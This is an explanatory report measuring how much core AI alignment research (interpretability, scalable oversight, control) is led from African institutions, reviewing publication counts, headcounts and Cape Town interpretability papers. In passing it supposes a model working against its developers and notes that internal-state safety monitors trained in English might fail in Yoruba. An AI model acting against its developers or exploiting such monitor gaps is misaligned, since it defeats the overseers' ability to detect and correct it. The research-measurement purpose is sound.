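# African-led research in AI alignment: how much exists and why there is so little

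## What counts as core alignment research and as African-led work

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. The field is small, and its researchers cluster in London and around San Francisco Bay, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer.

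Any count of African-led alignment research depends on how "alignment research" and "African-led" are defined. The list is fairly long if it includes every African paper about the harms of AI, but short if it includes only attempts to understand and supervise the most advanced models. Its length also depends on whether "African-led" refers to an author's employer, an author's nationality or the source of funding.

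### Three research areas

From here on, "core alignment research" means technical work on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, specifically in interpretability, scalable oversight or control.

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes inside and how that produces its behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but the network's abilities emerge from training, and in almost all cases nobody understands the mechanism behind them. One example in their review is a small network that does clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it. To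 find such mechanisms, they divide a network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Dividing the network is itself hard because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Older work called explainable AI had a more modest aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the example of a picture that marks which parts of an input most affected the output. A heat map over a chest X-ray is interpretability in this looser sense, but it does little to keep an advanced general-purpose model in line with anyone's intentions, so it falls outside core alignment research here.

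Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, when the shortage was of human time. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues wrote of a shortage of human ability, because the systems being supervised may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

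*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, gives the example of a person judging a move by AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go. The person may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. Experimenters can test whether watching the debate helps judges pick the right answer more often on problems they could not solve alone. Shah and colleagues concede that people may make systematic errors even on fairly simple questions, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats one such error as a challenge for the whole approach. Leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*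 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), but *Comprehension Audits* reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production.

Control is research on limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is not aligned. A control researcher might ask how much damage a model working against a company could do with access to its software before anyone stopped it. Shah and colleagues treat control as a second line of defence, behind the attempt to train an aligned model. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean monitoring any finished system and intervening where necessary, which would include a good deal of ordinary product maintenance. Control belongs in the core because it deals with the same danger as alignment research, a capable system acting against its developers' intent. Strictly speaking, though,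 it is not alignment, since it starts from the possibility that alignment has failed.

Researchers also use "alignment" for work outside these areas. Shah and colleagues describe training methods that should keep a model well behaved in unfamiliar situations, and they mention agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, as a longer-term bet. A count of core work alone therefore understates alignment research in the broad sense, in Africa and elsewhere.

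### The wider field of AI safety

"AI safety" is a much broader term than "alignment". Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, though they note that safety researchers often reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, apply the term to security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks, and treat alignment as a technical sub-field. Others define safety more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues leave out policy research, and *Methodology*, the scope note of a 2025 review of technical safety work, excludes misuse and resilience as well.

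The fields most often confused with core alignment research are robustness, fairness, misuse and governance. Robustness research tries to make models withstand unusual or hostile inputs. Fairness research examines systematic disadvantage to groups of people, misuse research deals with users who put models to harmful ends, and governance research covers laws, standards and institutions. Shah and colleagues sort dangers by where the fault lies, which helps with hard cases. If a hacker uses a model to attack a power grid, that is misuse. If a model running the grid burns out a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake. They use misalignment to mean that the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, which is the main problem core alignment research addresses.

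If a team in Kano tested whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hausa as in English, that would be safety research, since Bengio and colleagues list safety benchmarks across many languages among the open problems. It would still fall outside the core because it concerns misuse and robustness. This is not a judgement of its worth. Shah and colleagues leave governance out of their plan but describe it as at least as important as the technical side. Careful people could also disagree about how to classify some papers, such as one that uses interpretability methods to study fairness by examining whether a language model treats women and men differently.

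### Ways to call a paper African-led

The byline is the easiest evidence of who led a paper. In most experimental fields, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last, or senior, author heads the group. *Dominance and leadership in research activities* cites surveys of authors that support this. First authors contributed most, followed by last authors, while middle authors were less involved in conceiving or supervising the study. However, AI researchers do not always follow this convention. Shah and colleagues, for instance, list their core contributors alphabetically.

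Repeated counts of African authorship in health research show how much the result depends on which author position is counted. Of 358 cost-effectiveness studies on African countries, 64% had at least one author at an African institution, but only 23% had a first author there and 26% a senior author, according to *Growth and capacity for cost‐effectiveness analysis in Africa*. In *A bibliometric analysis of COVID-19 research in Africa*, the shares are 90.3% for any author, 78.5% for the first and 63.5% for the last. Senior authors at African institutions were slightly more common than first authors in the cost-effectiveness studies but clearly less common in the COVID-19 papers, so one share cannot be estimated from the other with a fixed ratio. Counting papers with either a first or a last author in Africa gives a higher total than counting one position alone. Among the 45 articles in *Imbalances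 in authorship, geographic and institutional contexts, and funding sources*, a review of work on gender and sexual health in Africa, ten had a first author based in South Africa, twelve had a last author there and six had both, so sixteen had at least one.

Nationality, birthplace and training describe the researcher rather than the job they hold. They can each involve a different country, since a researcher born in Lagos may hold a British passport and a doctorate from Toronto. Bylines don't list any of them, so anyone counting African-led papers has to look up biographies or guess from names.

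Much of what health researchers already call African-led would not qualify if the funder had to be based in Africa. *African-led health research and capacity building* uses the term for a US$135 million medical education programme and a roughly $180 million research programme on heredity and health, both supported by the US National Institutes of Health.

Choosing the research question is closest to what most people mean by leading, but who chose it is the hardest thing to establish from outside. African researchers can still choose the question when the funding is foreign. A centre at the University of Bristol, with funding from the Perivoli Foundation, runs open competitions for African researchers to secure an "Africa-led agenda", according to PARC's *Launch of the Africa Charter*. But in *Commentary on structural inequities in global health research funding and practice*, a Cameroonian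 researcher describes African investigators who design a study and then see a European institution take the title of principal investigator because it holds the relationship with the funder. We can't tell from one account how common this is, but it shows that a study's named leader may not be the person who originated it.

For example, an interpretability paper could have a Kenyan doctoral student at Berkeley as its first author, a South African professor at a university in Cape Town as its senior author, and a British foundation as its funder.

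| Rule | Deciding fact | African-led? |
|---|---|---|
| First author's institution | Berkeley | No |
| Senior author's institution | Cape Town | Yes |
| Nationality | Kenyan and South African | Yes |
| Birthplace or training | Both born in their home countries; the student is training in California | Yes by birth, mixed by training |
| Funder's location | Britain | No |
| Who chose the question | Absent from the byline | Unknown without asking the authors |

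From here on, "African-led" means that the lead or senior author works at an institution in Africa, unless a figure explicitly counts people by nationality or origin. The invented paper qualifies through its Cape Town affiliation. Anyone can apply this rule by reading a byline, and it bears on whether the continent has posts, supervisors and laboratories, which funders can do something about. The rule is fairly generous, since it counts the invented paper even though the student may have done nearly all the work in California.

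The rule's largest omission is Africans who work abroad. If the professor moved from Cape Town to London, the paper would no longer count, even with the same authors and results. A European on a short contract in Cape Town, meanwhile, counts in full. Authors with two employers are also hard to classify, and *Measuring health-related quality of life in Africa* records dual affiliations in 14 of 40 studies. Independent researchers, some of whom publish on web forums such as LessWrong, have no institution to count.

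Segun and colleagues present their paper in its abstract as the work of researchers and practitioners "from Africa", but some give addresses at Oxford and Cambridge, and the last author works at the University of Luxembourg. The paper counts as African-led because its first author works at the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa. It is not core alignment research, because its subject is the risks AI poses to African societies and what governments should do about them.

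### Who does alignment research

Companies, universities, nonprofits and state institutes all do this work. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI study models they build, while nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research work outside the companies and rely largely on donations. Transformer describes a shift away from universities towards companies and nonprofits, which have more money and move faster. Researchers at these different kinds of employer often collaborate. Sharkey and colleagues include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tel Aviv University, and nobody with an African address, although the author list of a single review is too small a sample to represent the field.

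Government institutes joined the field most recently. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023. It is the largest government team in the field, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada also founded institutes after the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Segun and colleagues found none in Africa in 2025.

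The field grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It gained a university base in 2016, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for it at Berkeley. By then, DeepMind in London had begun to offer alignment researchers more time and money than universities could. According to Transformer, funders and researchers in the field still often share the same few buildings.

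## How to count where AI safety research is done

Three kinds of measurement are relevant to where AI safety research happens: counts of articles by country, classifications of conference papers by topic, and headcounts of people in the field. None gives Africa's share of core alignment research. The country count uses a definition of safety that covers far more than core alignment, the topic classifications don't include countries, and the headcount lists organisations but not where their staff live.

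### Articles by country

The largest count by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its online Research Almanac ranks countries by how many English-language articles on AI safety they produced from 2019 to 2024, and separately by how many of those articles were in the most-cited tenth for their year.

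| Rank | All safety articles | Most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 11,829 (21%) | United States, 1,643 (30%) |
| 2 | China, 6,772 (12%) | China, 916 (16%) |
| 3 | Germany, 2,588 (5%) | United Kingdom, 313 (6%) |
| 4 | United Kingdom, 2,471 (4%) | Germany, 264 (5%) |
| 5 | India, 2,327 (4%) | Australia, 230 (4%) |
| 6 | Canada, 1,486 (3%) | Canada, 209 (4%) |
| 7 | Australia, 1,186 (2%) | Singapore, 165 (3%) |
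| 8 | France, 1,159 (2%) | India, 100 (2%) |
| 9 | Italy, 1,047 (2%) | Italy, 100 (2%) |
| 10 | Japan, 931 (2%) | South Korea, 99 (2%) |

No African country appears in either column, but this is weaker evidence of a lack of safety research than it looks. Japan is last in the first column with 931 articles, so South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya could each have had several hundred without making the list. Based on figures in *The state of artificial intelligence research in South Africa* (Pouris, 2025), South Africa produced about 0.32% of the world's AI publications between 2013 and 2022. With the same share of safety articles, it would have had about 180. Even if safety made up five times as large a share of its AI research as the world average, South Africa would still have missed the top ten.

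The counting rule is also generous. An article counts for a country if at least one author gives an address there, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the almanac, so a paper by nine people in California and one in Nairobi counts once for the United States and once for Kenya. Having one author in Africa is a much weaker requirement than being African-led, as the counts of health research showed.

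Missing addresses have the opposite effect. Articles without a known country stay in the world total but aren't credited to any country, which lowers every country's share. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, 28% of distinct organisations in the database behind the almanac have no country listed. Small and little-known institutions seem more likely to be among them, which would lower African counts more than American ones, though I know of no test of this.

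The Observatory also uses a statistical classifier to decide which articles concern safety. Its staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop it, and when colleagues labelled 256 of them a second time, the two sets of labels agreed on 75%. In testing, about 73% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and it found about 80% of the safety articles. If those rates held across the whole almanac, roughly 41,000 of some 56,000 flagged articles would be about safety, and the classifier would have missed another 10,000. The flagged total would therefore be fairly close to the actual total of about 51,000. A single country's total might be further off, especially if it is small and the country's researchers favour topics near the edge of the definition.

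The shares are unstable from one edition to the next. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, gave the United States 40% of about 30,000 articles, or about 12,000. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, gave it 30% of about 45,000, or about 13,500. The current US share is 21%, or 11,829 articles.

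The last drop in the American share can't be a real decline. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so dropping 2018 from the window and adding 2024 should have raised the American total. The most likely cause is a data revision in October 2025, when the Emerging Technology Observatory changed how it matches authors to institutions. The Observatory warned in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* that corrected affiliations had lowered some publication counts, though it did not mention AI safety. It also dropped the commercial database Web of Science, which removed about 7% of publications, but it found that the loss was spread fairly evenly across regions. It gave no reason for the earlier fall, from 40% to 30%. During that period the American count rose by about an eighth while the world total rose by half, so other countries grew faster, the total took in more articles with no recorded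 country, or both. If one update can lower the largest producer's share by nine points, the measure is too coarse to detect an African share of perhaps 1%.

Countries below the top ten can still be counted. The Observatory publishes a free dataset that flags the AI safety works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Documentation*). Joining those flags to OpenAlex's own country data would give a figure for each African country. But Jahn's *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* describes how users noticed that many records had lost their affiliations after OpenAlex released a new version in November 2025. Only around 6% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had any (Jahn, 2025, *Decrease in affiliation metadata*). An analyst would do better to start from the September 2025 snapshot, which predates the change, and to check what share of records still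 lack a country.

### Why one count finds 56,000 papers and another 2,328

If 11,829 articles are 21% of the total, the total is about 56,000, and China's figures give the same result. A public classification from 2026 gives 2,328. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

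The true difference is larger than the gap between the two totals, because the almanac stops at 2024 and the classification runs into 2026. From 2019 to 2024 the three conferences accepted only 585 safety papers, about one for every hundred articles in the almanac. They accepted the other 1,743 in 2025 and 2026, when safety rose to 6.1% and then 8.3% of accepted papers.

Part of the remaining difference is that the almanac also covers journals, preprints and every other conference. The rest comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's deliberately broad definition, which covers research that helps AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. A paper on keeping a car's vision system accurate when the camera image is noisy would count, and so would a paper on racial bias in a hiring tool. The conference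 classification would put the first under reliability and the second under ethics.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applies a similar classification to ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, adding venues for language processing and AI ethics to the three above. The two classifications give similar results for the core areas.

| | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
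| Papers classified | 55,794 | 69,290 |
| On AI safety | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Core total | 830 | 876 |

The agreement between the two counts supports an estimate of somewhere under a thousand core papers, but the counts share many papers and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Silva did test the labels against a model from another family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics at all, and on 85% about whether that concern was central to the paper. After allowing for chance, the 85% is only moderate agreement. This second judgement matters a lot because it cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

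Each paper also gets only one main topic, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception might be classified under interpretability or under "scheming and deception". The three-conference data include 34 papers on scheming and deception and 53 on monitoring. Adding both groups to the core would raise it from 830 papers to 917, so anyone using these data should report the result with and without them.

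Neither classification includes a count by country. The three-conference data include a search of the papers' full texts for known safety organisations and for the funders that authors credit. The organisations found to lead the most papers were MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, with 48, the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. However, an organisation is only a rough guide to location. The search also covered a fixed list of names, so it would have missed a university department in Accra or Rabat that published an interpretability paper unless that department was on the list.

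### People instead of papers

A 2025 estimate put the field at about 600 full-time technical researchers and another 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is the sum of guesses at the number of full-time staff at each of 68 active organisations, based mostly on their websites. The guesses are 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute.

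The list has no column for location, but some organisations' names show where they are based. Groups at named American universities, including Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Wisconsin, account for 56 posts. Three British entries, the AI Security Institute, a Cambridge research group and a London hub, account for 75, and a group at Peking University accounts for 10. Together these are fewer than a quarter of the posts. The large companies have staff in several countries and some of the small organisations work remotely, so their names don't show where people work. None of the organisations is African. A Nigerian who worked from Lagos for a group in Berkeley would be included in the total, but nothing in the list would identify them as Nigerian or as based in Lagos.

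The estimate mostly measures employment at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. A reader objected that many university researchers do safety work without ever using the label, and the conference data support the objection. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers with a retrievable full text, about 600 had a confirmed tie to a known safety organisation or funder. Among the 2026 papers, 150 of 954 did. Most safety papers now come from people whom such a headcount would tend to miss. These people might be the majority in Africa too, because research there is more likely to start with a lecturer who has one good interpretability paper than with a new institute. The list also contains smaller errors, such as two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 staff and the other with 40.

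### The activity index

If Africa's share of core alignment papers turned out to be 0.5%, whether that was surprising would depend on its share of all AI research. The activity index compares the two by dividing a region's share of a narrow field by its share of a wider one. An index of 1 means that the region does as much of the narrow field as its output in the wider field would suggest, and 0.5 means half as much.

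Pouris compared South Africa's share of the world's AI research with its share of research in all fields. Between 2013 and 2022 the country produced 4,933 of 1,536,741 AI documents in Web of Science, or 0.321%, and 238,973 of 30,861,543 documents in all fields, or 0.774%. Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.41. Pouris reports 0.42, but the article's yearly figures add up to 4,610 AI documents instead of 4,933, which would make the ratio 0.39. By any of these figures, South Africa produces well under half as much AI research as one would expect from its share of all research, and this shortfall is in AI research as a whole, not just alignment.

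Alignment research should be compared with AI research as a whole. Sub-Saharan Africa had 0.83% of AI publications in 2024, and the Middle East and North Africa together had 4.27%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Techweez (2026) and iAfrica both reported these as shares for the whole period from 2013 to 2024, but they are the 2024 values from a chart covering those years.

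Another 37.33% of the publications have no known region. Leaving them out raises sub-Saharan Africa's share to 1.3%. This is the better baseline for a hand count, because nearly every paper in one would have an address. It assumes, however, that African papers are missing addresses no more often than others.

The share for all of Africa is harder to calculate because the report groups Egypt, Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia with the Middle East. It must be between 1.3%, the sub-Saharan share, and 8.1%, which would be the figure if the Middle East had published nothing. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, counted over 5,300 African AI publications in 2025. That would be around 2% of the AI Index's world total for 2024, about 258,000, but the two counts come from different datasets, which can differ widely. Pouris counted 1,071 South African AI publications for 2022, while the International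 Science Council (2025), using OECD figures, reported about 4,000 for 2023. One year's growth doesn't explain a nearly fourfold difference. Stanford HAI has promised figures for every country by the end of 2026, which would allow Africa's share to be calculated directly.

A rough index is already possible for the largest producers. The United States has 21% of the almanac's safety articles and had 7.3% of all AI publications in 2024, which gives an index of 2.9. Its share of AI publications was about three percentage points higher a year earlier, which would give 2.0. China has 12% of safety articles and 17.8% of AI publications, which gives about 0.7. The second digit of these figures isn't meaningful, but they do show that the United States works disproportionately on safety, broadly defined, and that China does not.

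We know sub-Saharan Africa's share of AI research in general but not its share of core alignment research, so we can't calculate its index. If the region's researchers took part in core alignment work at the same rate as in AI generally, about 11 of the 830 conference papers (1.3%) would have an author there. Finding five would give an index of about 0.5. With 11 expected, chance alone would produce five or fewer about 4% of the time, so five papers would be fair evidence of a real shortfall, but eight would not.

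This calculation can mislead because the 830 papers come from three very selective conferences, which accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, while the AI Index counts publications of every kind. African researchers may be scarce at those conferences whatever their subject. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025) matched the affiliations of authors at the same three conferences from 2006 to 2025 to the income level of their countries, and found low- and middle-income countries clearly under-represented, more so in recent years.

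Splitting the index in two deals with this:

(African share of core papers ÷ African share of all papers at the same conferences) × (African share of all papers at those conferences ÷ African share of all AI publications)

The conference share cancels out, so the product is the ordinary index. The first bracket measures a gap specific to alignment, and the second measures a general difficulty in reaching the top conferences. If African authors had 0.3% of the core papers, 0.3% of all papers at the three conferences and 1.3% of AI publications, the overall index would be 0.23 but the first bracket would be 1. The gap would then come entirely from the difficulty of reaching the top conferences, which a funder's programme to interest Africans in alignment would not address.

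### Counting the 830 core papers

The missing number is within reach because the three-conference classification is public, paper by paper. At five minutes each, reading 830 bylines takes about 70 hours. I would do it like this:

1. Take the list of 830 and have two people check a random sample of the labels, including some papers from neighbouring topics such as monitoring.
2. Copy every author's affiliation from the first page of the paper itself, since catalogue records are often incomplete, and match each institution to a country.
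3. Record three things for each paper: whether the first author, the last author and any author at all has an African address. Note shared first authorship, alphabetical author lists and double affiliations instead of forcing them into a rule.
4. Check every apparent African case by hand, and then a random sample of the rest to see how many the matching missed.
5. Repeat the matching for a large random sample of the other papers at the same conferences, to get the first bracket of the index.

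A count of African-led work needs to record whether a paper has any African author, as well as whether its first or last author is African, because the AI Index credits a country for a single author. If the ratio's numerator counts only papers with an African first or last author and its denominator counts papers with any African author, the ratio will be too low even where there is no gap.

Someone with less time could read a random sample of papers. If none are African-led, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true share. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen papers include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With none in a sample of 300, we can be 95% confident that the true share is under about 1%. The limit is slightly tighter when the sample is a large part of a short list.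 If 300 papers sampled from a list of 830 included none, we could be 95% confident that the whole list had at most six, or 0.7%.

An empty sample of 300 could not separate an alignment gap from the general research gap, because it only limits the share to 1%, and sub-Saharan Africa has only about 1.3% of AI publications. A true share just under 1% would mean an index of about 0.75, which is only a modest shortfall. Reading all 830 papers and finding none would be stronger evidence. If we treat those papers as a sample of what the field produces, the limit falls to 0.36% and the index to under 0.3.

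The rule also assumes a random sample, which the first 300 results of a web search are not, and it accounts only for sampling error. Silva, for example, found no mention of Black or African-diaspora communities in the abstracts of the 2,182 safety papers and reported a 95% range of 0 to 0.18%. (The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.14%, but Silva used a slightly more cautious formula.) Silva notes that such ranges leave out classification errors, and a manual check found that the model had missed mentions of Black communities in papers elsewhere in the data. A byline count can also miss papers if the software fails to recognise an African university's name.

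Even a perfect count of the 830 would cover only main papers accepted at three conferences. Silva's wider set of ten also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. The share of research missed varies by topic. Control has its own specialist organisations but only nine papers in one classification and two in the other, so most of that work must appear elsewhere. The share probably varies by region too. Many newcomers first publish in workshops, and preprints are free to post, whereas a main conference paper must get past reviewers who reject most submissions. If African alignment research is mostly a few years old, conference counts will understate it more than they understate work from Berkeley or London.

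Workshop papers and preprints usually list affiliations, so the same procedure works for them once someone has found and classified them. Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers often publish first, are harder to locate geographically. Many authors use pseudonyms and few name an employer, so someone would have to ask them which posts came from Africa.

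## The African-led work that exists

Until someone reads those 830 bylines, the best evidence is a list made by hand. The one below comes from organisations' websites, funding applications, preprints, workshop programmes and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety discuss their plans. The search was in English and included a separate search for interpretability studies of African languages, but none for scalable oversight or control. Finding nothing in those two areas, or in French-speaking Africa, is therefore fairly weak evidence that nothing exists.

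The search found a handful of organisations, most of which teach or work on policy. It also found two interpretability papers, both from Cape Town, but no African-led paper on scalable oversight or control.

### The organisations

AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, does the most technical work of the safety organisations on the list. Leo Hyams founded and runs it. Its purpose is to develop talent in Southern Africa for dealing with AI risk, according to its donation page, *AI Safety South Africa*. Much of its work has been teaching, and two of its introductory courses had more than 100 participants each, according to a funding application on Manifund, a fundraising website. That application and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* together name six team members. Its research is mostly on evaluations, which are tests of what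 AI systems can do or tend to do. Hyams led four people who completed four bounties, or prize tasks, for Britain's AI Security Institute. In early 2026 the organisation also ran a fellowship that included work on multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when AI systems interact.

The ILINA Program in Nairobi leans towards law and governance. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has law degrees from Strathmore in Nairobi and from Harvard, and has recently worked on legal liability for highly capable AI, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The program's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* covers AI safety governance and then the basics of social science research. The 2026 fellowship also had a technical track for applicants with programming and quantitative skills. Fellows attended weekly seminars from April to June and were to spend at least 20 hours a week on a project from August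 to November, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*. Any papers from those projects are probably still to come.

The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the Global Center on AI Governance lead the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which they launched on 28 September 2025 with British and Canadian government money. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who was then the Initiative's interim director, said the aim was to have Africa's priorities represented in global debates while advancing research, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The hub's research plans, listed in the UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus*, include ethnographic studies of gender-based violence involving AI, disinformation detectors for African languages and ways of probing African-trained systems for weaknesses, none of which is core alignment research.

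The hub's teaching may matter more for alignment. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a planned course in technical AI safety at honours level, which in South Africa is the year after a bachelor's degree. It also lists research positions for fifteen honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. These plans would train a useful number of beginners, but one doctoral position is a small base for a research group.

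AI Safety Nigeria is at an earlier stage. Ayuba Tuodolo founded it and leads it with three colleagues, at least two of whom also hold roles in effective altruism groups. They organised what they describe as Nigeria's first AI safety summit, started reading groups at two universities and ran a first training session in December 2025, according to *Learn & Launch*, the group's funding application on Manifund. The application lists no research papers, and volunteers had done most of the work with little or no outside money. AI Safety Zambia, a newer group dating from 2026, offers to test AI systems for weaknesses and collects reports from the public of scams, deepfakes and discrimination.

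The Equiano Institute is the only group on the list that set out to be an alignment laboratory. In its 2023 Manifund proposal, *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*, the institute promised to train African safety researchers and develop interpretability methods for African models and datasets. It asked for $120,000 and raised $2,450. A month after the launch, Jonas Kgomo of the founding team reported more than 40 researchers on five projects. Most of them came from Meta, OpenAI and American universities, so the laboratory relied heavily on people employed elsewhere.

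By about 2024 Kgomo was describing the institute as a "responsible AI research lab for Africa and the Global South". It had trained United Nations diplomats, run a fellowship on governance and technical alignment, and helped OpenAI with models for African languages. Its two research agendas were now the policy and economic effects of AI, and all its researchers were volunteers. The institute still existed in August 2025, when a paper by Segun and colleagues listed it as an affiliation of one author, but the interpretability laboratory in the proposal does not seem to have been set up.

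The field has fewer people than the number of organisations suggests. Abungu advised Equiano as well as coordinating ILINA. Claude Formanek was on Equiano's founding team and later became research manager for the Cape Town fellowship. Shock helps lead the hub, co-wrote ILINA's main paper on evaluations and supervised one of the two interpretability papers. If Shock took a job abroad, several of these groups would lose a senior researcher.

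### Interpretability

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) investigates where language models store information about African languages. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state at one layer and tries to predict something from it, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds, that layer probably contains the information. Aduah and Meyer trained probes on every layer of seven models, using text in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Nigerian Pidgin, to identify parts of speech, named entities such as people and places, and the topics of news articles.

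A probe can also succeed by memorising. It might learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb" even if the model has encoded no grammar. To control for this, Aduah and Meyer assigned each distinct word in the part-of-speech dataset a fixed random label and trained a second set of probes to predict those labels. Grammar doesn't help with random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. If a probe scored 85% on real labels and 70% on random ones, selectivity would be 15 points, and most of the 85% would be little evidence about what the model had encoded.

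Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo, whose language family is scarce in the models' training data. Grammatical information was strongest in the middle and later layers, while information about an article's topic was spread across all layers. Models adapted to African languages generally encoded more about them than models built for a hundred languages. In probes for named entities, two models trained without Luganda outperformed a third trained with it, apparently because Luganda resembles other Bantu languages the two had been trained on.

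This is careful work, and other researchers can reuse the random-label test. However, Aduah and Meyer applied established methods to models with 126 million to 550 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Their work counts as interpretability, but it is only distantly related to overseeing advanced systems.

The strongest paper on the list is *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026). It studies Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the largest model in the earlier study. The paper examines whether the model represents the same content similarly across African languages, and whether changing the model's internal state can make it write about a particular African country.

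For the first part, they put the names of 44 cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western, into 37 sentence templates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated the resulting 1,628 sentences into nine African languages and three others, Danish, Finnish and Quechua. Said and Shock then recorded Gemma's internal state for each sentence, as a long list of numbers, at twelve of its 60 layers. In each language they averaged the states for African content (*μ_A*) and for Western content (*μ_W*) and took the direction from one average to the other:

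*v* = (*μ_A* − *μ_W*) / ‖*μ_A* − *μ_W*‖

Dividing a vector by its length leaves only its direction, and two directions can be compared by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. About a third of the way through the model, the average cosine between two African languages was 0.75, against 0.35 between an African language and one of the other three. The gap was much smaller at the last layer, 0.82 against 0.74. Part of the pattern crossed language families, so similarity between related languages can't fully explain it. Family still mattered, since Yoruba and Igbo were closer to each other than to Hausa at eleven of the twelve layers, although all three are Nigerian languages.

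Said and Shock are rightly cautious about this result. No independent speaker checked the machine translations, so a quirk in how Gemini translates into African languages could produce some of the similarity. Swahili also appears in eight of the African language pairs, and this overlap makes the significance tests look stronger than they are. In a smaller comparison using another model, Aya Expanse 32B, African languages differed from Finnish at only two of eleven layers.

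A side result from Said and Shock may matter more for alignment. They trained a probe on English sentences to tell cities, languages, foods and landmarks apart, then tested it on the other languages. At the same layer, it was right 71% of the time in Danish, 61% in Swahili and 26% in Yoruba. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some proposed safety monitors also read a model's internal state, so one trained only on English might fail in Yoruba in the same way. Said and Shock did not test a safety monitor, but someone could with much the same equipment.

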